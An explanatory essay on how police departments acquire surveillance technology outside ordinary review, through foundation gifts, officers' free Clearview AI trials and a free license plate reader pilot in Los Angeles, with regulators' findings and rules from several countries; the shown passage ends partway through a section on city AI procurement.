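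Unlike New Orleans, Los Angeles had a rule for gifts. The Police Commission, a civilian board, had to approve every donation from the foundation, and the city council also had to approve any worth more than $10,000. ProPublica found no record that the council had ever voted on the Palantir gift. In December 2013 the commission took less than five seconds to accept another gift, 50 experimental stun guns worth more than $48,000 from their manufacturer, and the council later approved it without debate.

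Some companies donated to the foundations that paid for their products. IBM gave the New York City Police Foundation between $10,000 and $25,000, and the foundation helped fund a surveillance center that runs on IBM software. Palantir sponsored a Los Angeles foundation event for $10,000 in 2013, several years after the foundation bought its software. Motorola and Raytheon both gave to the Los Angeles foundation while competing for a $600 million radio contract. Motorola, which gave more than $164,000, won the contract over Raytheon, which had donated equipment worth $311,000. ProPublica's findings do not show that a gift led to any contract, but they do show that few people were in a position to check. New York's comptroller and conflict of interest board said they did not track the New York foundation's donations to the police.

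Foundations can also hold records that the public could demand if a police department held them. Two groups went to court over this in Atlanta, where the police foundation has paid for surveillance cameras. According to EFF, a Georgia court decided that the foundation must follow public records law for some of its actions and purchases on behalf of police. The ruling helps people who already suspect a purchase was made, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the purchase beforehand.

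### San Francisco's vote

San Francisco's police received a much larger gift in 2025, for a center where officers watch drone video, street cameras and license plate readers in real time. Elected officials voted on it, although a critic told Mission Local (2025) that nonprofits like the one behind this gift let police take money from wealthy interests without oversight. The city requires the Board of Supervisors to approve any donation to the police with a market value above $10,000. The Police Commission accepted the gifts on June 4, and on July 29 the supervisors voted 9–2 to accept the company Ripple's gift, free use of an office valued at about $2.1 million (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Resolution No. 387-25*, 2025).

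In *Resolution No. 388-25* (2025), the San Francisco Board of Supervisors also accepted about $7.25 million in equipment, services and money from the San Francisco Police Community Foundation. Together the two gifts make up the $9.4 million that EFF attributes to Chris Larsen, who co-founded Ripple and started the foundation. The San Francisco Mayor's Office also credits a second donor, the foundation Crankstart. A week earlier, the supervisors had voted on a separate $866,500 package that included a massage chair and a coffee machine for police stations (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2025), whereas New Orleans' council never voted on a system that searched most of the city's police records.

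San Francisco therefore shows that gifts do not always avoid review, but its review had gaps. The police sublease on the office took effect on May 22, almost ten weeks before the supervisors approved it. The supervisors also waived competitive bidding for anything the police bought with the foundation's money. The free office was available only until the end of 2026, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 165-25* (2025) gives the time bidding would take as a reason for the waiver. An expiring gift can pressure a council much as a grant deadline does.

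More than half of the $9.4 million was for twelve drones, their docks and related software. The city's surveillance ordinance no longer required a vote on police drones, because Proposition E had exempted them, but the rule on gifts still did. A vote on a gift may not include an assessment of the technology, however. The foundation offered another $3 million in 2026, and the form attached to the draft resolution covers bidding, matching funds and disability access but not privacy.

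That draft, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Accept and Expend Gift* (2026), also leaves about $2.1 million for technology that the police will choose in the second and third years. Supervisors who accept the gift would approve a sum and a general purpose, much as Seattle's council did before its police bought a drone. The Police Commission approved the gift on July 15 and left the decision to the supervisors, according to 48 Hills' *Billionaire Chris Larsen gifts more millions to SF’s growing surveillance state* (2026).

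### Useful tests and donors' priorities

Supporters of donations argue that they let departments try tools they could not otherwise afford. New Orleans, for example, had one of the country's highest murder rates and never spent more than $2.5 million a year from its general fund on its murder-reduction program, while Palantir's software and support for police can cost millions of dollars a year. Donations have also improved police practice. In the late 1970s, New York's police foundation bought bulletproof vests when the city was short of money, and a former officer told ProPublica that this persuaded officials to treat them as necessary equipment.

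The gift to New Orleans was a poor test, though, because the professors evaluating the city's strategy did not know the software was part of it. Palantir's white paper cites a 21.9% drop in murders between 2011–2012 and 2013–2014 as a success for the city's program. But one of the professors, Nicholas Corsaro, found no statistically significant decline in the neighborhoods the call-ins targeted, and the citywide drop did not last. After six years, the public still had no good evidence on whether the software had helped. If the council had reviewed the gift at the start, it could at least have asked for an evaluation of the software.

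The argument from poverty doesn't fit Los Angeles either, because its police could have paid for Palantir from a multibillion-dollar budget. Steve Soboroff, the president of the city's Police Commission, said that the department had little discretionary money, but he also praised the foundation because applying to it "cuts all the red tape, or almost all of the red tape". Some of the steps this avoided would have given the public a chance to object.

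In Los Angeles, the chief's office usually told the foundation what to buy and from which company. This reduced the influence of elected officials and the public, but it generally did not let donors set police priorities, which is what critics worry about. Larsen has played a more active part in San Francisco. He spent more than $250,000 supporting Proposition E, according to 48 Hills, and his foundation's 2026 letter limits its money to technology and infrastructure for the center. Refusing the gift would not give supervisors $3 million to spend on something else. But the voters passed Proposition E and the mayor welcomed the center, so Larsen may be paying for something the city wants anyway.

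A rule like San Francisco's lets elected officials refuse a gift, though it does not settle whose priorities should prevail. It also adds little delay, since the supervisors finished voting within eight weeks of the Police Commission's approval. The rule would probably have covered Palantir's software in New Orleans because it counts a gift's market value instead of what the city pays, but the council there would first have needed the power to vote on it.

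## Free trials for individual officers: Clearview AI

The mayor of New Orleans signed the agreement that brought Palantir's software to the city. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face searches to police, got its software into departments by offering free accounts to individual officers, without a signature from anyone in charge. An officer uploads a photo of a face. The software measures the face's features, compares them with more than three billion pictures the company copied from Facebook, Instagram and other websites, and returns similar faces with links to the pages they came from.

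BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview's marketing materials through more than 140 public records requests. The company offered trials to seemingly anyone with a police or government email address and told users to "run wild". Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. In a November 2019 email, Clearview told police in Lakeland, Florida, that the app "only takes one minute to install". Slack and Dropbox sell office software in much the same way, by getting employees to try a product and then press their employer to pay for it.

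Like Palantir's gift, a free Clearview account avoided the budget and bidding steps of a purchase. A free pilot for a whole department still needs approval from someone who runs the department, but an individual officer could open a Clearview account before any manager, lawyer or technician had looked at the product. The officer only had to accept the company's standard terms and could run the app on an ordinary phone. The New Daily (2020) reported that one Australian federal officer used it on a personal phone, apparently without security approval.

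Courts could also be unaware that police had used Clearview. In late 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked a colleague in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in reports, and the colleague replied that "you can keep it general". A lawyer for a protester arrested in Miami learned from a television station that police had used the tool to identify the client.

Surveillance ordinances like Seattle's cover borrowed software, so in principle they would cover a trial account. But a department cannot submit a tool for review if it does not know its officers have it. Even a ban can fail for this reason. Alameda, California, banned facial recognition in December 2019, but its police kept using Clearview until at least February 2020 without city officials' knowledge. Officials told BuzzFeed News that the free trials made the use hard to track.

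### How far the trials spread

In 2021 BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 publicly funded American agencies whose employees had apparently used or tested Clearview. A confidential source had supplied data on searches from 2018 to February 2020. BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool* explains that reporters listed an agency only if the data showed at least one search by someone associated with it. They corrected misspelled and misplaced names, removed agencies they could not confirm existed, and asked the rest for comment.

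The data showed almost 340,000 searches by more than 7,000 people. Of the 1,803 agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or worked with the tool, 210 denied any use and 1,159 did not respond. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. The list depends largely on one leaked source, and agencies have confirmed less than a fifth of it. Some searches were only demonstrations at trade shows or officers looking up colleagues.

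An agency's denial is weak evidence that its employees haven't used Clearview, because 69 agencies first denied using it and then found that their employees had. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, told BuzzFeed News that "our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own". The captain later found that a few officers had, and that they had used the trial to investigate threats against schools. Officials at 34 agencies said they had discovered employees using the tool without approval. Since most agencies never answered, the true number is probably higher.

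In several places, review began only because a reporter asked questions. Los Angeles police banned commercial facial recognition after BuzzFeed News asked about nearly 475 searches by more than 25 officers and investigators. An instructor at a training center run by the Washington National Guard had signed up for Clearview without permission and added it to a course for police officers.

The company also recruited users abroad. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021) found users at agencies in 24 countries outside the United States. Authorities in four of those countries investigated what their police had done, and their findings show how existing review duties worked in practice.

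### Australia: an assessment that nobody started

Clause 12 of the Australian government's privacy code for agencies requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment, a written study of how a project will affect people's personal information, for every project with a high privacy risk. *AFP ordered to strengthen privacy governance* (2021), from the office of Australia's privacy commissioner (OAIC), reports that members of a child exploitation unit led by the Australian Federal Police (AFP) used free Clearview accounts from November 2, 2019, to January 22, 2020. They uploaded faces to test the tool and, in some cases, also to try to identify suspects and victims in active investigations.

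The assessment was therefore due before the first upload. None of the ten members who registered wrote one, or did the shorter check for whether a project needs one. They thought the risks were manageable in a "limited trial" and that finding offenders and protecting children mattered more, according to iTnews' *Australian Federal Police restricts free software trials after Clearview AI*. Commissioner Angelene Falk rejected that argument.

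Falk also blamed the force's management. A law blog's *Clearview, OAIC and the Federal Police* (2021) reproduces that part of the decision. The force's policies did not address free trials, and its training did not explain how to recognize a high-risk project or who had to assess it. At least three of the users had received no privacy training in the previous year. The force kept no access logs and had no record of many of the uploaded images. In January 2020 a spokesperson said the police did not use the tool, and in February the force refused three freedom of information requests because it had found no records.

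Falk ordered an independent assessor to examine the Australian Federal Police's privacy practices and required the force to update its training. The force's *Privacy Impact Assessment Register* now lists a September 2024 assessment of another facial recognition system. That is an improvement on 2019, although the register does not show whether the assessment came before the force first used the system.

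Even full compliance in 2019 would not have guaranteed much outside scrutiny, because the unit that wanted the tool was responsible for the assessment. It could ask the force's privacy officer for help.

### Canada: 521 searches

Federal institutions in Canada had to assess any new or substantially modified program that involved personal information, send the main assessment to the country's privacy commissioner, and tell the commissioner about such plans early enough to discuss them. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021) found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, opened 19 Clearview accounts without taking any of these steps. In the commissioner's view, facial recognition was clearly a substantial modification, so the rules applied before the first search in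 October 2019.

The duty failed because it depended on local supervisors. The RCMP let its members try new techniques with local approval and left supervisors to decide whether an assessment was needed. Only its manuals on information technology mentioned assessments, and it had no training material on conducting them. Seventeen of the 19 accounts were free trials, but the RCMP had paid for the other two and still did no assessment, so free access explains only part of the failure. The rule referred to programs, and a supervisor may not have thought of a few accounts as a program.

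RCMP headquarters did not know that its officers were using Clearview. On January 29, 2020, the RCMP told the commissioner that it had not used the software. The internal experts it had consulted were unaware of the officers' accounts. The RCMP corrected the statement after news broke in February that someone had stolen Clearview's client list, which included the RCMP.

In May the RCMP reported 78 uses. It described 45 of them as tests on officers, other consenting people or objects, and said the rest were attempts to identify victims or find a suspect. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP replied that one use could involve several searches for the same person. The commissioner found this conceivable but did not accept that it accounted for the difference. About 85% of the searches remained unexplained. Only about 6% appeared to come from the unit that identifies child victims,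 although the RCMP had presented identifying those victims as its main reason for using the tool.

The commissioner found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting information from a company that had gathered it unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that the law did not require it to check a supplier's compliance and that it lacked the expertise to do so. Lack of expertise is a reasonable objection for an officer with a trial account, but it is also a good reason to send such offers to a specialist before anyone accepts them. The RCMP still accepted the commissioner's recommendations, and in March 2021 it set up a unit to assess new investigative techniques.

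### Sweden: a fine for unauthorized use

Swedish police had a similar duty to assess the risks before processing this kind of data, but did not. According to the police, a few employees had used Clearview without authorization. Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, still held the police authority responsible because it had not taken sufficient measures to make sure its staff followed the law (*Police unlawfully used facial recognition app*). IMY fined the police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, and ordered more training.

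A fine gives managers a reason to check for officers' free accounts, but it comes too late to protect the people in the photographs. Computer Weekly reported that IMY could not determine what had happened to the pictures or whether Clearview still held them. IMY told the police to have the company delete them by September 15, 2021, and to notify the people affected where confidentiality rules allowed.

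### New Zealand: review after the test

Unlike the other officers, those running New Zealand's trial first consulted police lawyers and privacy staff. They also briefed an internal governance group, which supported the trial. The police manual already required a risk and legal assessment of proposed projects, with more scrutiny as a project matured. But according to New Zealand Police's *Assurance review of emergent technologies* (2020), the advisers said that a privacy impact assessment and formal legal review would be necessary only if the test went well and police wanted to keep using the software. This differed from the failure in Australia because police had tied the full review to adoption, and they never adopted the tool.

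The review calls the trial, which ran in February and March 2020, "non-operational", but it also reports that three users ran 49 searches with real case data. Another 133 searches used photos of police volunteers and other available images. None of the three users reported a positive result, and police bought no licenses.

The team did not consult the country's Privacy Commissioner or get approval from the Police Executive, the force's senior leadership, according to *Use of emergent technologies* (2020) by IPCA, the independent authority that handles complaints about police. Police could generally decide whether to consult the Commissioner. 1News' *Police commit to new rules after unauthorised trial of facial recognition technology* (2020) reports that the head of the force, who took office in April 2020, was seemingly unaware of the trial.

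The review found that police had been "reasonably conservative" with new technology, and IPCA, which oversaw it, agreed with the outcome. The praise deserves some caution because the police group that wrote the review had also given privacy advice on the trial. The review also lists close to 20 technologies that police had tested or introduced, including a program for copying darknet sites that was first used without formal approval. In reply to an information request, New Zealand Police (2020) said their high-tech crime group routinely tries new tools. A rule that applied only at adoption would not have covered many of these experiments.

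### Making the trial a trigger

New Zealand's police responded in September 2020 with a policy that requires approval for the trial itself. The version in New Zealand Police's *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* (2024) has five steps:

1. The person proposing a tool checks with a technology assurance team whether the policy applies.
2. If it does, the proposer writes a short proposal.
3. The team checks that the proposal is ready and whether it needs expert advice.
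4. The team and a working group assess the proposal against ten principles, including necessity, lawfulness and proportionality. Specialists add a privacy or security assessment if the proposal needs one.
5. A security and privacy group decides whether to approve it, and a senior executive decides whether to endorse the approval.

Police expect this to take four weeks in most cases. The trial must then follow an approved evaluation plan, and police need a second approval, based partly on the trial's results, to adopt the tool. The policy also covers functions that a vendor adds to a product police already have, so facial recognition switched on in an update needs review too.

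Routine replacements and upgrades that add no significant new capability are exempt, as are tools that do not affect police dealings with the public and gather no new data about people. The proposer still has to report an exempt tool so that police have a complete list. In an emergency, staff can take a request directly to the senior executive. Staff who are unsure whether the policy applies are supposed to assume that it does.

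Biometric Update's *Facial recognition policy for New Zealand police outlines acceptable use* reports that police set up the assurance team after the Clearview trial to weigh privacy, security, legality and ethics, while procurement focuses on money. But everyone with a vote in the process works for the police. A panel of outside experts advises police when asked, and police have promised to publish that advice where possible, according to New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies*. After seeing a draft of the policy, the panel questioned why the policy should not apply to tools that the public never deals with directly.

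The best recent evidence on how the policy works is New Zealand Police's handling of an app that turns an officer's phone into a license plate reader. Only four police vehicles had built-in readers in September 2026, so the app could make plate readers common. Police published the outside panel's advice on mobile plate readers in August 2025, finished a technical test of the app in January 2026, and then approved a field pilot. They have also published the approval paper and a privacy impact assessment. Clearview's software also ran on officers' phones, but the public learned of it from the press in 2020. Still, police chose which documents to publish, and we can't tell from a published success how many officers try tools without asking.

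Approval at the start also does not control what happens later. RNZ's *Police too loose with number plate recognition system, review finds* (August 2025) reported that anyone with a police email address could search Auror, a privately run plate reader system, without saying why. This included many people who had no reason to search it.

The Toronto Police Services Board, a civilian body that oversees the city's police, adopted a policy on artificial intelligence in 2022, after Toronto officers had also used Clearview. The policy sorts tools into five levels of risk. Police may not adopt a tool in the highest level, and they need the board's approval before they obtain or use one in the next two. Because the rule covers use as well as purchase, it applies to free accounts. The board is more independent of the officers who want a tool than New Zealand's internal groups are, but it also relies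 on police to notice the tool and put it in the right category.

BuzzFeed News reported that Utah's legislature passed a bill in 2021 that bars state agencies from accepting free trials of facial recognition. A ban is easy to understand, but it also stops agencies from running careful tests at no charge.

After March 2020, Clearview began to require a superior's approval for trials and an administrator to monitor use. A vendor can enforce such a rule at sign-up, before an officer runs a single search, so it usefully supplements a police policy. But the company can drop the rule at any time. By 2021, Clearview stated on its website that officers had to enter a case number before each search. This makes searches easier to trace but suits a trial poorly, since someone testing the software on volunteers has no case.

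### Evidence without live cases

The main objection to reviewing trials is that agencies need trials to gather the evidence for a review. Clearview advertised its software as "100% accurate" without citing independent research, so police had good reason to test it themselves. Some learned enough from their trials to reject the software. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, searched for two known people, got no useful results and concluded that the software did not work as advertised. Police in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches and decided not to buy it.

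Officers would not have discovered the most serious problems with Clearview however many searches they ran. An agency needed to know how the company had collected its pictures, whether that was legal, and what it would do with the photos officers uploaded. The Utah Department of Public Safety turned Clearview down because it could not verify how the company gathered its data. An agency can ask how a company gathers its data before anyone opens an account.

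The trials also produced little evidence of the software's value. Officers rarely recorded what they did, and a department learns little about accuracy from searches if it does not know which results were right. An officer in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial, and afterward the department could report only that the officer knew of no resulting arrests. The RCMP could not explain most of its searches.

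A test can use different kinds of photographs, and the risks vary accordingly.

| Photographs | What a test can measure | Main risk to people |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting volunteers | Whether the software finds known people | Strangers' pictures appear in the results |
| Closed cases with known answers | Performance on real police footage, including wrong matches | The vendor receives pictures of people who did not agree |
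| Live cases | Whether the tool helps an investigation | Police may also pursue someone the software matched wrongly |

Tests with volunteers can be informative. In early 2020 a person with access to Clearview ran more than 30 searches for BuzzFeed News, some of them with computer-generated faces. Any match for those faces would be false, yet two of the searches returned real people. One was a girl in Brazil whose school had posted her picture on Instagram. Both false matches came from artificial faces of people of color, while the artificial white faces produced none. The sample is too small to establish an error rate, but the results give an agency good reason to investigate further before buying.

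However, volunteers' photos are usually clearer than the pictures police work with. A lieutenant in Fort Wayne, Indiana, whose department paid for Clearview, said that images from a typical robbery were often too poor for it. Images from closed cases are a better test. The department already knows who is in them, so it can count both missed and wrong matches, and nobody comes under suspicion because of the test. But the vendor still receives the images, and it may be impossible to learn later what happened to them, as IMY found in Sweden.

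Clearview is hard to test safely even with volunteers, because every search runs against billions of pictures of people who never agreed to take part. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compared this to placing them in a permanent police lineup. A short check of where a product's data comes from and where uploads go should therefore come before any test. After that check, a test with volunteers or closed cases can reasonably come before the full review and supply evidence for it.

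Searching for a suspect in an open case is deployment, even if the officer has a trial account. In Forest Park, Illinois, Clearview correctly identified a Black woman suspected of stealing an engagement ring, but it also matched her picture with three other Black people who had nothing to do with the crime. BuzzFeed News found no wrongful arrests from Clearview searches, but other facial recognition tools had by then contributed to at least three wrongful arrests, all of Black men. A full review before live searches can require an officer to confirm a match by other means and record the outcome. These steps also make the trial more useful as evidence about the tool.

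The case for an exception is strongest when a child is in danger. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, said they had used Clearview in child exploitation cases, where four weeks is a long time to wait. New Zealand's emergency route allows for such cases. After the Canadian investigation began, the RCMP limited its use of Clearview to identifying child victims and responding to imminent threats of death or serious injury. It also required a senior officer to approve each request, which created a record that the original trial accounts had not.

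## A free pilot: license plate readers in Los Angeles, 2026

Officers often signed up for Clearview before anyone else in their department had looked at it. In Los Angeles in 2026, by contrast, the police asked permission for a free trial of license plate readers, and both a civilian board and the elected city council considered it before it started. Nine of the council's 15 members voted to stop the trial, but stopping it required ten votes, so it went ahead.

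### The votes

Los Angeles police already used plate readers from several companies. In July 2026 the department said it would not immediately renew its agreement with Flock Safety, because it was worried about who owned the data and who could see it (Fortune, 2026). Days later the public learned that the department was negotiating a new Flock contract, according to *What the Flock is going on with Mass Surveillance in LA* (Los Angeles Council District 13, 2026), a newsletter from Councilman Hugo Soto-Martinez's office.

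In September the Board of Police Commissioners, which oversees the department, voted 3–0 to approve a ten-year, $235 million contract with Axon, a competitor of Flock. It also approved a separate three-month pilot of Axon plate readers on streetlights, at no cost to the city, according to MyNewsLA's *LA City Council to Consider Review of Police Camera Contracts* (2026). The paid contract then went to the city council, as *LAPD ALPR Pilot Approved as Axon Tech Deal Heads to City Council* (2026) reported. The free pilot would have started without a council vote if nobody had objected.

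On October 6 the council voted 10–4 to take up the pilot, on a motion by Soto-Martinez and Council President Marqueece Harris-Dawson. Two weeks later its Public Safety Committee recommended a veto, 3–2. On October 27 the full council voted 9–6 for the veto, but it needed ten votes to send the agreement back to the commission (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*). Harris-Dawson voted against the veto, which would have passed with his support.

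By early December, there seem to have been no news reports on whether the cameras were running or whether the council had voted on the $235 million contract. In November, Councilwoman Nithya Raman, who had backed the veto in committee, defeated Mayor Karen Bass with 52.7% of the vote, according to MyNewsLA's *Raman Wins LA Mayor's Race; Bass Concedes, Promises Smooth Transition* (2026). The mayor typically chooses the members of city commissions, so the police may eventually have to ask a more skeptical board for any extension.

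### The case for a test

The pilot involves 30 cameras, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). A subcontractor, Ubicquia, would clamp them to streetlights and power them from the lights. *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council* (Jany, 2026) reports that the agreement would allow hundreds of devices. The higher figure may include a later expansion.

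Dean Gialamas, the police department's chief information officer, called the pilot "a test of technology" to see whether it suited the department and the communities asking for cameras. He told the committee that police would evaluate the cameras and report back before making any longer-term decision. Officials also promised new data rules that would take effect with the pilot. The city would own all the data, only certain officers could search it, and nobody could share it or put it to unauthorized uses. State law already bars the police from giving plate data to federal or out-of-state agencies. Before making a stop based on a match with a list, an officer would have to verify the plate and confirm the alert through an independent source.

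The police chief announced new guidelines to the whole department on October 16, ten days after the council took up the pilot. The department had already drafted changes by then, so the council's review did not cause them, though it may have sped them up.

Councilman Bob Blumenfield, who represents the area chosen for the cameras, offered to support a separate discussion of the department's policy but did not want to delay a pilot on which people had already spent time and money. His reluctance is a mild form of what Collingridge called entrenchment, and it arose before any cameras were installed. Councilwoman Traci Park argued that plate readers help keep neighborhoods safe while the department struggles to recruit officers.

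A three-month test can show whether cameras work on streetlights and how many useful alerts they produce. It is less likely to show whether 30 cameras reduce crime, since crime in a few neighborhoods varies from month to month for many other reasons. It also provides little evidence of how officers will use the data once the system is routine and the council has stopped monitoring it.

### The critics' case

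Before the pilot began, Soto-Martinez wanted an independent auditor to examine how Los Angeles police and outside agencies had used plate data, the Board of Police Commissioners to oversee any sharing of data outside the department, and fewer police employees to have access to the system. Councilwoman Eunisses Hernandez said the promised policies did not exist yet. According to MyNewsLA's *Divided Council Approves License Plate-Reader Pilot Program for LA* (2026), she also accused colleagues of condemning federal immigration enforcement while expanding surveillance that could put immigrant families at risk.

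The request for an audit is the most persuasive of these points, because the police already had years of plate data and nobody needed new cameras to study it. The *Review of Los Angeles Police Department Automatic License Plate Reader System* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Inspector General, had looked at how well the existing readers worked over two months in 2025. An audit of who searched the data, and why, would have addressed the critics' main worry more directly than the pilot could.

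Critics also worried about errors. A May motion before the Los Angeles City Council (2026) stated that misreadings had led to wrongful stops and arrests, disproportionately of Black and Latino residents. The police rule on verifying alerts addresses this problem if officers follow it.

The same motion asked the commission not to start any new contracts or pilots with Flock. This was a request, so it would not have bound the commission. It also named only Flock, so it would not have covered a pilot with Axon, even though Axon's cameras do much the same job.

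Gialamas said the streetlight cameras would not use facial recognition or any analysis focused on people, but Ubicquia advertises that its AI can identify pedestrians as well as vehicles and plates. Both statements can be true if the police leave some functions switched off. A report like the ones Seattle requires would have to cover the unused functions too.

### Ten votes to stop, six to proceed

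The Los Angeles City Council's *City Ethics, Elections, and Governance. Charter Amendment* (2026) reproduces Section 245 of the city charter, which makes a commission's decision final after a set period unless two-thirds of the council votes to review it. Overturning the decision also takes a two-thirds vote. The pilot's opponents therefore needed ten of the council's 15 votes each time. They got exactly ten on October 6, and one fewer would have let the pilot start without a committee hearing.

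The two-thirds rule was a compromise. In 1991 voters let the council take over decisions made by city commissions, whose members the mayor usually picks. A later rewrite of the charter limited that power. George Kieffer, who led one of the groups that rewrote it, said the two-thirds requirement was meant to make a veto "a pretty extraordinary act of council", according to the Los Angeles Times' *City Council’s political trump card raises abuse of power accusations* (2014). But the council overturned or altered at least 22 decisions in the five years before that article, including one about a homeowner's privacy wall.

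Many of those disputes were about buildings, and council members tend to defer to the colleague whose district is affected. This makes it easier to reach two-thirds when the local member wants a veto. Blumenfield, the local member for the cameras, wanted the pilot, so the same habit may have kept the opponents from getting a tenth vote. But many of the drivers the cameras record will come from other districts.

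Two features of a rule like this are easy to confuse: the default, which is what happens if the council does nothing, and the number of votes needed to change it.

| Rule for a 15-member council | If the council never votes | If members split 9–6 against the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds can veto (Los Angeles) | Pilot goes ahead | Pilot goes ahead |
| A majority can veto | Pilot goes ahead | Pilot stops |
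| A majority must approve | Pilot does not start | Pilot does not start |

The threshold decided the outcome on October 27, because every member voted and a simple majority could have stopped the pilot under either of the other rules. The default matters more for tools that never attract attention. If no council member had noticed the pilot, a majority veto would have been as useless as a two-thirds veto. San Francisco's Proposition E has the same weakness.

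Members might have voted differently if the pilot had needed their approval. Soto-Martinez asked for safeguards before the cameras went up, not a permanent ban. With six supporters, the police would have been two votes short of a majority and would have had a reason to accept an audit to win those votes. Under the charter, however, they only needed to keep six members' support. The council also generally cannot rewrite a commission's decision, so it could not approve the pilot with conditions attached. Councilman John Lee, who supported the cameras, made a nonbinding request that the commission audit the pilot's results and confirm that safeguards were in place before any expansion.

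The argument for a high threshold is that civilian commissioners had already reviewed the pilot, and they would have little purpose if the council could easily reopen each of their decisions. This seems right for routine matters but is harder to accept for a new surveillance system, where much of the disagreement is about values and the commissioners are not elected. A charter could keep the two-thirds rule for most decisions and require ordinary council approval for surveillance technology, as other cities' surveillance ordinances do.

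Los Angeles already requires a council vote on donated plate readers. The council voted in September 2025 on equipment from a charity, the Los Angeles Police Foundation (Los Angeles City Clerk, *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council*, 2025). In January 2026 it approved another donation, for the Wilshire area, by 10–4 (Los Angeles City Clerk, *Official Action of the Los Angeles City Council*, 2026). But a company can lend the police similar cameras for three months without a council vote.

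In November voters changed the veto's timetable but kept the two-thirds requirement. They approved all eight city measures on the ballot, according to MyNewsLA's *LA Council Prepares for New City Charter Proposals* (2026), including one that gives the council 15 calendar days to take up a commission's decision instead of five council meeting days. The council took up the Axon pilot 14 days after the commission approved it, so it would have met the new deadline. The same measure lowers the required number of council meetings from three a week to one. If the council switches to weekly meetings, members may have only two chances to object to a pilot before it becomes final.

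### When the free service continues

The Los Angeles cameras stayed off during the council's review because nobody had installed them yet. Reviewers have less control over a system that is already running. Denver's Flock cameras, for example, stayed on for about ten months after the council rejected the contract extension. Mayor Mike Johnston's office first justified this by pointing to a task force that was reviewing the technology, according to EFF. The review could equally have been a reason to pause the system, and local groups campaigned to have the cameras turned off in the meantime.

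Police in Fall River declined to pay for ShotSpotter's gunfire detection and then used it free, without overruling a council. EFF also mentions the system's frequent false alarms. Free service removes the objection about cost, but officers still have to respond to each false alarm, and they may arrive expecting a gunman. EFF gives no end date for the free service. It says companies make such offers because they are betting that the money will come later.

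Officials in both cities refused to pay for the tool, but that did not settle whether the police would stop using it. A council could settle this in advance by requiring every free agreement to include a shutdown date that only a further vote can extend. The three-month limit in Los Angeles is a start, but if the police ask for three more free months, the commission could presumably grant them, and opponents would again need ten votes.

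Denver's police have since moved on to drones that fly to emergency calls. They arranged trials with two competing suppliers: Flock, whose trial was due to run through August 2026, and Skydio, which works with Axon. Testing both is better than testing one, because the city can compare them and is less dependent on either company. But it can also lead officials to choose between two drones without having decided whether they want any. Drones can also carry plate readers, which could extend the use of a technology that Denver's council has argued over for more than a year.

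### How often pilots become contracts

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how many free trials lead to purchases. Critics of free trials often assume that most do, and they may be right. The available evidence consists of individual cases, in which some trials led to purchases and others didn't.

A recent drone pilot in Los Angeles led to a planned multiyear contract, with most of the money coming from a charity. The city's police flew drones to emergency calls in a six-month trial that logged about 3,000 flights. *LAPD on Track to Launch Drone as First Responder Program* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Board of Police Commissioners unanimously approved a $2.1 million donation to expand the program and sent it to the mayor and council. CBS News' *LAPD receives $2.1 million donation to expand drone program* reports that the donation, together with a $1.8 million grant meant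 for fighting retail theft, would pay for a three-year contract with Skydio. In contrast, New Zealand's police and several American departments tried Clearview and did not buy it.

These cases can't show how often trials lead to contracts, because journalists and campaigners are more likely to write about a trial that leads to a controversial contract than about one that ends when an officer loses interest. Calculating that rate would require a list of every trial agencies started, including the ones they dropped, and few places keep such a list. San Francisco's new six-monthly count of police tools could eventually help.

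Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a conversion. Denver's Flock pilot ended with the cameras coming down, but the city then switched to Axon's plate readers, so the pilot counts as a conversion only if researchers track the technology rather than the product. A high conversion rate would not prove that trials trap agencies into buying, because agencies should buy tools that work. It would be more useful to know how often agencies had agreed in advance on what result would lead them to reject the tool. Gialamas promised an evaluation in Los Angeles, but the commission had approved a ten-year contract with Axon before the test began. The results can still inform the council's decision on that contract if the council waits for them.

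## Low prices: how seven US cities buy AI

Cities commonly set a cost threshold, a price below which employees can buy something without competitive bidding or central review. In some cities, an office worker can therefore buy a cheap AI tool without asking anyone, whereas Los Angeles police had to ask a civilian board before accepting free cameras. In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found that such purchasing rules, written long before AI tools existed, help determine who gets to examine an AI tool. They interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024, and compared the answers with the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies.

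The sample is small and leans toward large cities. The researchers began with their own contacts in four cities, who led them to three more. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities of more than 500,000 people, and only three in cities of fewer than 200,000. Sixteen worked in IT or innovation departments, and the researchers interviewed no vendors or residents. The interviews are good evidence of how a tool can get past a review, but not of how often it happens. Johnson and colleagues still conclude that most AI reaches local governments outside formal purchasing. They may be right, but even their interviewees didn't always know what AI their cities had. One said their city had never bought AI, while colleagues said it had.

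### What a shortcut skips

The study describes six common steps in a full city purchase, which Johnson and colleagues present as five stages in their slides. First, a department identifies a need. The city then issues a solicitation, often a request for proposals that describes what it wants, and vendors answer in detail. In the third stage, review and award, employees score the proposals. A procurement specialist, called Liz in the study, showed the researchers a purchase in which ten evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as its project plan. They then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. In the fourth stage, contracting, the city and the winner may negotiate who pays if a resident sues over biased results. Some cities also require a council vote on every contract. In the last stage, adoption, employees start using the tool.

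A tool can reach adoption without most of this.

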